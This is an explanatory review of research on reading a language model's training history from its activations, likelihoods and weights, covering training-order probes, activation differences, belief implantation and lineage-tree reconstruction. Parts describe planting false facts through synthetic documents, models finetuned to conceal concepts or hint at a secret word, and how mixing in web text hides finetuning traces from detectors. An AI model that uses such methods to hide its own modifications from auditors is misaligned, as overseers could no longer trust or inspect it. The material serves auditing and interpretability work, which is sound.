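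The two probes did about equally well at most of the last ten tokens of the prompt. Matching the activation statistics lowered accuracy more than random selection did at only two of them, or possibly three. Matching the logit statistics affected the same two tokens more strongly. Counting out of ten makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because the ten include the marker before the name and the first token of the name, where there is no trace for matching to remove.

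At each token, they also had the model write 20 continuations of up to ten tokens, and matched names on how uncertain and varied these were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most tokens. Matching names on the model's predictions at earlier tokens had almost no effect at most tokens.

That last test comes closest to Drori's suggestion, but it may not measure the right thing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they used the likelihoods of previous tokens, but the statistics named in their published plot are measures of entropy and the model's highest log probability at each earlier position. Neither shows how well the model predicted the token that actually appeared, because the model can give a high probability to a different token.

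### What matching can't rule out

Matching only works with narrow bins, but these leave few names. The table shows how many of the 12,800 names available for training the probe remained after matching on the six activation statistics.

| Bins per statistic | Names left, question mark | Names left, last token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,159 | 3,958 |
| 20 | 3,012 | 1,469 |
| 35 | 634 | 275 |
| 50 | 159 | 63 |
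| 65 | 47 | 14 |

If a statistic follows a bell curve and spans eight standard deviations, matching within five equal-width bins leaves about a fifth of the original difference between the groups. With 20 bins, only about 1% remains. But when the bins are so fine that only 14 names remain, no probe can learn much in 2,048 dimensions, so matched and random names would give equally poor results whatever the cause of the trace. Comparisons with around 20 bins are probably the most informative.

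A less obvious weakness is that the researchers matched only the names used to train the probes. They tested every probe on the same unmatched held-out names, so a probe trained on matched names could still benefit from a difference in confidence during testing.

Suppose the activations have only one useful direction, and the two stages lie 1.2 standard deviations apart along it. Confidence accounts for 1.0 of this gap and something else for the other 0.2. After perfect matching on confidence, the training names differ by only 0.2, which is still enough for the probe to find the direction. On unmatched test names, the gap is still 1.2, and the probe is right about 73% of the time. On matched test names, it would be right only 54% of the time. A probe trained on random names would use the same direction and also score 73% on the unmatched test names, so matching would appear to have no effect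 even though most of the accuracy came from confidence.

If the stages differed only in the matched statistics, perfect matching would leave the probe nothing to learn, and it would score about 50%. The results are therefore good evidence that the matched statistics are not the whole explanation, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues say in their summary. The results are much weaker evidence about how much those statistics contribute. Scoring the same probes on a matched test set would help settle this.

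Matching is also limited by the accuracy of the measurements. If the statistic used to measure the model's confidence about a name had a correlation of 0.7 with its real confidence, perfect matching on that statistic would still leave about half of the difference in real confidence between the stages (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Matching on several statistics at once should leave less, but there is no way to know how much less.

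Another possible explanation, not on the list, is that the probes detect how much the model can still retrieve about a person. Activations for recent names vary more. At the last token, pairs of second-stage names had an average cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.52 for pairs of first-stage names. A model that can still retrieve that one name belongs to an actor and another to a politician should produce more varied activations than a model that has lost those details. One could test this explanation by matching names on how many of their training questions the model still answers correctly.

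The conference version still leaves the trace unexplained. According to its abstract, activation magnitudes, losses and confidence do not seem to account for it. Krasheninnikov's slides from March 2026 mention a mechanistic study of what the direction encodes.

### Where the direction might come from

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that the direction already existed in the pretrained model because the lines from four separate runs were roughly parallel. The directions are also somewhat similar across different parts of the prompt. The probe for the last token in one run had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with a probe for an earlier, different token in another run, not far below the 0.53 when both probes were for the last token.

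The familiarity directions make this idea more plausible, because it is useful for a pretrained model to distinguish names it has information about from names it doesn't. All the invented names would start at the unfamiliar end, which fits the probes' failure before finetuning. Each stage would then move the names it trains on towards the familiar end. On this account, finetuning would place the names along an existing direction, and the pretrained model wouldn't need a record of time.

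One could test whether finetuning created the direction instead by training a model with random initial weights through six stages. If the centroids still lined up in order, pretraining would not be necessary for the effect. The researchers list this as an open question.

They also consider whether a model could benefit from tracking the order of its training data. The data may be "bursty", with documents on the same topic close together. If the model has just trained on several articles about an election, the next one may well be about the election too. A model that favoured recently learned information would then have a lower loss, so training would reinforce the ability to distinguish recent information from old.

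If the direction predates finetuning, the bursts must have occurred in pretraining, where developers usually shuffle the documents. The order of pretraining isn't completely random, since the later Olmo 3 stages contain more code and mathematics, but these are a few very long stages rather than frequent short bursts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this main objection themselves and consider the explanation less plausible because of it.

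The direction might not benefit the model. Training on a name could change the model's activations for that name in a typical way because the model gets better at predicting text about it, and later training could undo most, but not all, of that change. This would explain most of the results without assuming that training rewards the model for keeping track of time, but it doesn't identify the part that survives 30 epochs of mixed training.

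## Telling finetuned knowledge from pretrained knowledge

In the six-stage experiment, the model first saw every name during finetuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could therefore separate one stage from another, and trained names from untrained ones, but they did not test whether activations separate finetuned knowledge from pretrained knowledge. They raise the concern that a model might detect recent changes to itself and treat them differently from older knowledge.

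A probe trained on invented and real names wouldn't show whether a model's activations distinguish finetuned from pretrained knowledge, because "sjdhf" and "Cleopatra" look different before any finetuning. Using only real names would mix up finetuning with fame, because the people a pretrained model doesn't know are mostly obscure. A cleaner test could start from a model like the one that Zheng and colleagues pretrained on invented people and then finetuned on other invented people. If both groups appeared equally often and in the same kinds of sentences, the names would differ only in when the model learned them.

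### Subtracting the base model

If the original model is available, one can run the same text through it and the finetuned model and compare the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of general text that had nothing to do with the finetuning data. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they computed

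δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_base).

Averaging the changes in activations over many texts reveals any change that finetuning makes on all of them. Suppose finetuning adds the same vector b to every activation, plus a vector five times as long that differs for each text. If the text-specific vectors are unrelated, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them to a hundredth of their length, leaving b plus an error about 5% as long as b.

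To find out what δ represents, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a prompt in which several words each appear twice, joined by an arrow. This pattern leads the model to output a word for whatever the inserted vector most resembles. They also added δ to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With δ added, it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

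The experiments covered 33 finetuned models, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one was the cat model. GPT-5 then had to describe the purpose of the finetuning, and another language model graded its description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details. In some runs, GPT-5 could also send test prompts to both the original and the finetuned model.

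| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Results from δ and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Results from δ, no test prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore reveal the topic of the finetuning far more reliably than its details. Because the vector δ is an average over unrelated texts, it can show that a model was finetuned on baking, but not which of the model's beliefs about baking came from the finetuning.

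The subtraction needs no labels or finetuning data, but it does need the base model, which outsiders often cannot obtain. A probe for training order needs access only to the final model, but training the probe requires labelled examples from known stages.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes on the activations of a base model and 20 finetuned models, each finetuned to conceal one of five concepts. The activations were averaged over each answer. The probes could identify which concept a model was concealing even when the text was off-topic or identical for all the models. There were only four models per concept, so the probes may have relied on other peculiarities of those models.

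#### Narrow data and broad data

The base model doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor of the finetuned model. For five false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the model as it was before chat-tuning, the broad training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The difference then covered both chat-tuning and the false-fact training, yet GPT-5 identified the false-fact training about as well as it did with the immediate predecessor. The false-fact training was both narrower and more recent than chat-tuning, so this comparison alone doesn't show which property made it dominate. But chat-tuning on its own left little or no detectable trace, which suggests that narrowness matters. Subtracting activations across a whole sequence of stages might therefore reveal the narrowest stage but little about the order.

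Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they replaced the component of the finetuned model's activation along δ with the base model's component. This raised the loss on the finetuning data in all three models tested. On general text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if the push was harmful there. In a Gemma model it raised the loss slightly, but so did the same replacement along other directions.

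Mixing general text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of both, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of the base model, but the model also learned the false fact less well. Learning declined much less in the other two models. A model can therefore learn something in finetuning without leaving this kind of trace, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the model wasn't finetuned.

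In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off when they varied the amount of finetuning data. They trained versions of Qwen3 1.7B on six false facts and measured δ on 2,000 unrelated web texts. Training on fewer synthetic documents made the fact less prominent in the activations, but also weakened the model's belief in it. Adding web text to 8,000 synthetic documents made the fact less prominent while preserving the belief, but required more computation. The two papers share several researchers and much of their method, so this result is not fully independent confirmation.

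### Implanted facts and truth probes

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues examined the implanted facts themselves. A language model wrote tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false statement as true. In one set, the false statement was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with the same number of ordinary web documents. They did this for 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

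They trained a probe to separate ordinary true and false statements, using 200 quiz questions unrelated to the implanted facts. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the truth. For most facts, the probe usually classified the implanted version as true and the real one as false. It did this much less often for the implanted facts that were most obviously false.

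However, the probe also gave high scores when a system prompt (a hidden instruction at the start of a conversation) asserted the false fact. Prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while finetuned models usually kept to it. A high score can therefore reflect either a lasting change in the weights or something the model has just read.

#### A probe that looks for the difference

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

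The implanted true facts are an important control. Without them, a probe could recognise a falsehood merely because it came from finetuning, and the researchers cite the work on training order as one reason to worry about this. With the control in place, the probe still detected most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible falsehoods about earlier events.

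They then removed the implanted true facts so that the probe could use any trace of finetuning. Detection improved for the plausible earlier events, though the probe still largely missed two of the five. It did not improve for the later events, all of which still passed as genuine. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a direct test of the boundary.

That result is compatible with the 90% accuracy for early and late names because the task was harder. Both statements in a pair concern the same subject. If finetuning makes the whole subject of cake baking look recent, "450°F" and "350°F" may look equally recent, and the probe has to detect which claim the model learned. In the training-order experiments, too, the trace was much weaker for individual questions than for whole names. Slocum and colleagues also had only 59 subjects to train their probe on, compared with thousands of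 names.

Where the stricter probe succeeded, it may have detected the style of the synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break such a probe's direction into more interpretable features. Some features responded to conspiracy theories and false statements, some to hypothetical situations, and others to words for what is normal as opposed to surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so a probe could identify implanted facts from these words without detecting disbelief or recency.

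### Features that follow the share of new facts

The models in these experiments learned about one subject at a time or a few dozen. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) used a broad range of topics and varied how much of the material was new to the model. They tested which questions about people, places and works a pretrained model could already answer, then used the questions to build seven finetuning datasets of equal size, with the share of unknown facts ranging from 0% to 100%. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on each dataset for different lengths of time.

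The more unknown facts a model trained on, the worse it answered other questions, especially after long training. To find what had changed inside the model, Dimakopoulos and colleagues ran the same questions through all the finetuned versions and recorded the activity of sparse autoencoder features at the middle layer. They kept a feature only if its average activity rose or fell consistently with the share of unknown facts and it stayed among the most changed features in all 1,000 random resamplings of the questions. Between 160 and 713 features met both criteria in each direction, at most 2.2% of the total.

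They then took the version of each model that had trained longest only on unknown facts, and strengthened or weakened one feature at a time while the model answered questions. The last column shows the result for the best single feature.

| Model | Accuracy after training on known facts | After training on unknown facts | Same, with one feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
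| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

Changing a single feature closed between a fifth and two fifths of the gap. Changing features that showed no trend mostly made performance worse. The researchers had chosen the features and their strengths using these same questions, but the gains were nearly as large on a separate test set. For the best features, the version trained on known facts also correctly answered 72% to 87% of the questions that the model newly got right. Changing one direction can't teach a model a country's capital, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Part of the apparent forgetting was a loss of access to those facts, as in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues.

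It is less clear whether these features cause the loss. The most effective interventions pushed the features well past their level in the better model instead of just restoring that level. Many of the recovered answers were countries or capitals, and two of the best Llama features activate on place names. Changing such a feature might help partly by shifting which kind of answer the model tends to give.

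The study shows that training on new facts leaves a different signature than training on familiar ones. Like δ, this signature is a property of the whole model. The features vary with the composition of the training data across many finetuned versions, but the experiment doesn't show that they would separate a new fact from an old one within a single version.

### From memorised text to an injected string

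A direct way to compare finetuned and pretrained knowledge is to train a probe on one and test it on the other. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, did this with memorised text. They first paired passages that Pythia-70M had memorised during pretraining, such as software licences, with reworded versions in the same style. They then trained a probe to separate the memorised passages from the reworded ones and tested it on a held-out pair.

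On 30 passages confirmed to be in the pretraining data, the probe was right 96.5% of the time at its best layer, compared with about 56% when the labels were shuffled. On a smaller set, a network with random weights showed about three fifths as much of the effect on average across layers, but none in the deepest layer. The signature in the deep layers therefore seems to come from pretraining.

Rupa and Andy then finetuned the model on a new string until the model could reproduce it, and applied the probe for naturally memorised text. The probe scored the injected string at 0.500, which is chance, at every depth but one, where it scored 0.521. They also injected five strings at once, trained a probe on four of them and tested whether it recognised the fifth. Its accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance.

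They interpret this narrowly, as a sign that the two kinds of memorisation differ when measured by a linear probe in a model of this size. Even that may be slightly too strong, because if 0.500 is the accuracy over equal numbers of injected strings and decoys, the probe would also get that score by putting both in the same class. It could have correctly classified the injected strings as memorised, then wrongly classified the very similar decoys as memorised too. The five-string test has a simpler weakness, since four examples are very few for learning a general pattern. In the six-stage experiment, probes trained on thousands of names did learn a pattern that applied to new names.

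The result is still a good reason not to assume that a probe developed on finetuned material will work on pretraining data. Rupa and Andy give the same caution about tests of unlearning, many of which use facts that researchers have added by finetuning.

### Could a finetuned direction order pretraining data?

The four earlier datasets also fell in order along the D5–D6 axis, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that one might finetune a pretrained model on two sets of invented names, compute the axis between them, and use it to order things the model learned during pretraining. They left this to future work.

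The idea is more plausible if the training-order direction already exists before finetuning, as they suspect. Pretraining order also leaves some trace in the likelihoods models assign to text.

But going from D1–D4 to pretraining data is a large extrapolation. Those four datasets had the same format as D5 and D6 and came only a few hundred to about two thousand training steps earlier. Even over so few steps, the oldest stages became hard to tell apart. Pretraining lasts far longer, so everything in it might bunch together at the old end of the axis.

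Most pretraining knowledge also has no single date. If a person appears in 1,000 documents scattered at random through pretraining, the average position of those documents will typically fall within about 1% of the midpoint. The same is true of anyone else who appears as often, so there is almost no order to recover. A person mentioned only once does have a date, but the model may have learned too little about that person for the name to leave a readable trace.

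Differences in frequency would also cause errors. On an axis that also responds to the amount of training and to familiarity, a famous person from early in pretraining could look more recent than an obscure one from the end. The resulting order might then be mostly a ranking by fame.

The best test of the idea would use an open model with a published data order, such as Olmo 3, whose later pretraining stages use different mixtures of text. A researcher could find names that each appear only within one short period of training, match them for number of mentions, and check whether the axis orders them by when they appeared. As a control, they could repeat the procedure on a checkpoint saved before the first of those periods. If the names fell in the same order there, the axis would reflect something other than when the model learned them.

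## Reading training history from likelihoods and weights

The order of pretraining data also leaves a trace that is detectable without a model's activations. Language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to texts seen late in training than to texts seen early. The difference is far too small to show when the model saw a single text, but it becomes clear over many thousands of texts.

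### Correlating likelihood with training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this difference to test whether one model descends from another. Suppose a developer suspects that a company's chatbot is a finetuned copy of the developer's own model. The developer knows the order of the training texts and can obtain the chatbot's log-likelihood for each one. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

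ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of texts and dᵢ is the difference between text i's rank by log-likelihood and its rank by position in training. It is 1 if every later text is more probable than every earlier one, and close to 0 if likelihood and position are unrelated.

For example, suppose four texts, listed in training order, rank 2, 1, 3 and 4 by likelihood, with 4 the most probable. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

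The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the chatbot is unrelated to the developer's training run. If the developer shuffled the data at random, all 24 possible orders of the four texts were equally likely. Four of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. This calculation is exact for any texts, however predictable. With many texts, one can compare the real order with random reshuffles, or use a standard formula, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did.

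The test relies on the developer having shuffled the data. If easy texts came last, even an unrelated model would give the later texts higher probabilities. The same problem arises between finetuning stages, because D6 may be easier to predict than D1. The test still works within a stage if the developer shuffled that stage's data.

Some texts are much more predictable than others, which hides the small effect of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore subtract the log-likelihood under an independent reference model and rank the texts by

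log p_suspect(text) − log p_reference(text).

A software licence might have a log-likelihood of −1.0 per token and a poem −3.5, while their positions in training make a difference of only 0.02. A similar reference model gives each text roughly the same score as the model being tested does, so subtracting the reference scores removes most of the gap between the licence and the poem. In a test of one Pythia model on 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size that had seen similar data in a different order.

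Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to over 40 finetuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases, although their detailed results seem to show seven exceptions. Four of the exceptions were small Pythia models. Finetuning had badly damaged the ability of three of these to predict ordinary text, and their loss on pretraining data was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the original models. Unrelated models, including Llama 3 8B, showed no significant correlation with Pythia's training order. One widely used Pythia model matched the order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, probably because it was mislabelled.

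The correlations behind these tiny p-values were weak, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero over 10,000 texts, but ten standard errors away over a million texts, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The test can also work without token probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave OLMo 7B three million short passages from its training data, sampled one next token for each, and recorded whether it was correct. The p-value was still 0.00016. But Potts (2026), who helped develop the test, writes in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* that it does not seem to help detect models trained on another model's answers, unless the number of answers is enormous.

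#### Ten passes over the same data

In a smaller experiment, Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a model of about three million parameters on 50,000 children's stories for ten epochs, with a new random order each epoch. The model's likelihoods for the stories were generally correlated with their order in each of the last four or five epochs. A story's position in the sixth epoch could therefore still affect its likelihood after the model had trained on every story four more times.

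The activation trace of the six stages also survived mixed training, but it settled at a roughly constant level. Here, by contrast, each epoch added its own order, and the older orders mostly faded.

### Why exact recall can hide the trend

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) had earlier concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation. Their paper, *Pythia*, introduced the Pythia models and published the exact order of their training data. They expected the models to memorise later texts more often. To test this, they gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorised sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, as expected if they occurred at random at a constant rate.

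A weak trend in likelihood is compatible with this result. Suppose likelihoods follow a bell curve, the top 1% of sequences count as memorised, and the correlation between likelihood and training order is 0.01. In batches of 512 sequences, the expected number of memorised ones would rise from about 4.9 at the start of training to 5.4 at the end. Chance alone would make the number vary by about 2.3 from batch to batch, so the counts would still look almost perfectly Poisson.

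Testing for exact recall also discards most of the evidence because, as Potts points out, strict criteria treat near misses and complete misses alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead averaged the loss over many texts from each of five points in a Pythia training run. The five averages were in training order at every checkpoint that Potts describes, but they did not separate in a model trained on the same texts in a different order.

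The texts that models can recite may also be unusual in how little the order of training affects them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes memorised sequences that appear many times in the data from those that do not. Training on other data constantly weakens the model's memory of the repeated sequences, so they stay memorised only if they keep recurring, and a sequence that recurs throughout training cannot be dated to one point in it. On average, training on other data has little effect on the remaining sequences, so they should fade little with age.

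#### How the effect of a batch fades

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured memorisation on a continuous scale in the same Pythia models. They wanted to know how much training on a batch raised its log-likelihood compared with what would have happened without it. Since nobody can observe that alternative, they used held-out texts to estimate it:

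effect = (change in the batch's log-likelihood) − (change in the held-out texts' log-likelihood).

Both changes are measured from just before the model trains on the batch. If the batch's log-likelihood rises from −3.10 to −2.95 while that of the held-out texts rises from −3.10 to −3.00, the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. This assumes that the two log-likelihoods would otherwise have risen by the same amount.

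The effect was largest right after training on a batch, then fell and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first epoch, the model had retained the most from the latest batches, and many earlier ones no longer had a statistically significant effect. Lesci and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Biderman and colleagues to the different measures and statistical methods.

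They suggest that the learning rate explains much of the pattern. Early in training, the model learns a lot from each large step, but these steps also overwrite what it learned before. Later steps are smaller, so the model learns less from them and forgets less.

Later texts need not be the best retained. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, inserting about 7,800 documents, each chosen at random from a matched pair. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect, yet a document's effect at the end of training depended only weakly on when the model had seen it. The effects of late documents had less time to fade, but they were probably also weaker to begin with because the learning rate fell steadily to zero. For example, an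 early document with a peak effect of 0.10 that keeps 20% of it would end with the same effect as a late one that peaks at 0.025 and keeps 80%.

The best-retained texts can even come well before the end. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured finished models' loss on their own training batches in order. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the model had the lowest loss on batches from before the drop. Their prediction of this curve relies partly on how much each update contributes to the final weights:

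contribution of step i = ηᵢλ × product of (1 − ηⱼλ) over all later steps j,

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient. An update counts for little if its own learning rate was tiny or if much weight decay followed it. A rank correlation looks for a steady rise, so it would miss part of such a pattern. Someone who knew the learning rates could correlate the likelihoods with the predicted curve instead.

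Banaei and colleagues also show that a single text gives little evidence of whether a model trained on it. Training once on a new document raised its log-likelihood per token by an average of 0.022 more than that of its matching document. Even with an almost identical model as the reference, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents found only 3.8% of the inserted ones. But 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection of documents. 89% of the average effect remained after the full sequence of finetuning stages that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant.

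### Reconstructing a family of models

Finetuning often produces several models, each of which can be finetuned into others. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) recovers the resulting family tree from likelihoods. The simplest case is a single sequence of stages with a model saved after each one, which forms a tree without branches.

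For each finetuning task, they compare two models f and m on a set of example questions and answers:

δ(f → m) = average of (m's log-likelihood per answer token − f's).

If m is a child of f, log-likelihood should rise from f to m on the one task that separates them and stay about the same on the others. If f is a more distant ancestor, log-likelihood should rise on two or more tasks. If f is a descendant of m, it should fall on at least one task, because going from f to m undoes some training. If the two models are on different branches, it should rise on some tasks and fall on others. The sign of δ therefore shows the direction of descent, unlike a symmetric measure such as the similarity of two models' answers.

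The score for "f is the parent of m" is

s(f → m) = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|).

The score is high when exactly one task improves and little else changes. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score in which every model except the base model has one parent.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer finetunes a base model R on mathematics to get P, then finetunes P on summarisation to get C. The average log-likelihoods per token are:

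| Model | Mathematics | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| R | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| P | −0.90 | −2.05 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.60 |

The differences between the rows give these scores:

| Possible parent → child | δ, mathematics | δ, summarisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → P | +0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| R → C | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0.10 |
| P → C | −0.10 | +0.45 | 0.35 |
| C → P | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.35 |

The true chain, R → P → C, has a total score of 0.90. A tree in which P and C are both children of R gets 0.65, and the chain R → C → P gets −0.25.

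Forgetting can make the method identify the wrong parent. If C loses everything it learned about mathematics, its log-likelihood there returns to −1.50. The score for R → C rises to 0.40 and that for P → C falls to −0.15, so C looks like a direct child of R. Large differences between tasks can cause the same mistake. If R starts at −2.50 on mathematics instead of −1.50, the score for R → C becomes 1.10, because the improvement in mathematics is much larger than the one in summarisation.

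#### Results on 25 trees

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each, using LoRA, three base models and seven tasks. They call the method above TRACE-Edge, which is unrelated to the TRACE benchmark. They also tested a simpler method, TRACE-Set, which lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the base model, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. For comparison, they reconstructed the trees using how often two models predicted the same next token. The figures are the share of models for which each method found the right parent.

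| Method | With training examples | With new examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| Similarity of predictions | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Make every model a child of the base model | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Picking parents at random would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models, but the method in the last row is a fairer baseline because it takes no more effort. With new examples, TRACE-Edge's lead over similarity is small compared with the variation between trees. On the trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE-Edge scored 0.233, lower than the method in the last row.

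The drop probably comes from weaker evidence about earlier stages. On training examples, models gave their ancestors' tasks a higher likelihood than the base model did in 22 of 24 cases (92%). On new examples, this share fell to 46%, while the likelihood of the model's own latest task still rose in 78% of cases. Likelihoods on the training examples therefore show traces of earlier stages that performance on the task as a whole often doesn't.

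The method also requires knowing the base model and the full list of finetuning tasks, and the collection must include every intermediate model. No model can have two parents, as a merged model would. Knowing the base model is the easiest of these requirements to drop. Ogawa and colleagues guessed the base model by choosing the one whose likelihoods varied least between tasks. They were right for 22 of 25 trees with training examples and 15 of 25 with new ones.

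### Reconstructing the tree from weights

Anyone with the models' weights can recover the tree of which model was finetuned from which, without examples of the tasks. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models and connect those that are close. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it is usually closer to its parent than to its siblings or grandparents. If every stage moves the weights by one unit and the movements are perpendicular, a child is 1 unit from its parent and 1.41 from its grandparent or a sibling. For models finetuned with LoRA, they use the rank of the difference between the weights as the distance. After two LoRA stages of rank 8, this difference has rank at most 8 between a model and its parent, and at most 16 between the model and its grandparent.

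Distance doesn't indicate which model came first. For this, Horwitz and colleagues use the kurtosis of the weights,

kurtosis = average of (w − mean)⁴ / [average of (w − mean)²]²,

which is high when a few weights are far from the rest. In their experiments it rose during broad pretraining and fell during specialised finetuning. The researcher therefore has to know which kind of training each model went through, since the wrong assumption would reverse the arrows.

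In tests on more than 500 image models, the method placed 96% to 100% of the connections correctly for LoRA models, 94% for fully finetuned models and about 90% when a tree contained both kinds. In a tree of 121 models with five generations, accuracy was 79%. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got one connection wrong.

Ogawa and colleagues also used weight distance on their language models and identified every parent–child pair in all 25 trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent. When a sequence of stages starts from a known base model, that starting point settles the direction, so weights are the better evidence whenever they are available.

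### What each kind of evidence requires

| Evidence | Access | What else one needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and training order | Token probabilities, or many sampled tokens | Training texts in their original, shuffled order | Whether a model comes from a particular training run |
| Likelihood by task | Token probabilities from every model in the family | The base model and examples of every task | Which model was the parent of which |
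| Weights | The weights of every model in the family | The kind of training each model had | Which model was the parent of which |
| Activations | The activations of the final model | Items from at least two known stages | Roughly how recently the model trained on other items |

If only the final model is available, neither method for reconstructing trees can recover the order of its stages. A model trained on mathematics and then summarisation may beat the base model on both tasks, but so may a model trained in the opposite order. The correlation test doesn't help either, because it checks an order the developer already knows. Activations are more informative, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues could order the earlier stages along the D5–D6 axis.

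Likelihoods might also reveal the training order in the six-stage experiment. One could subtract the original model's log-likelihood for each question and answer from the finetuned model's, then compare the average difference across the six stages. The result would help show whether the activation trace reflects more than the model's confidence.

The activation probes could usually tell a single D1 name from a single D6 name, while likelihoods barely reveal whether a model has seen a single document. Some of this difference may come from repetition, since each name appeared 20 times within one training stage and each document appeared only once. We can't tell how much comes from activations themselves until someone applies both methods to the same model and data.
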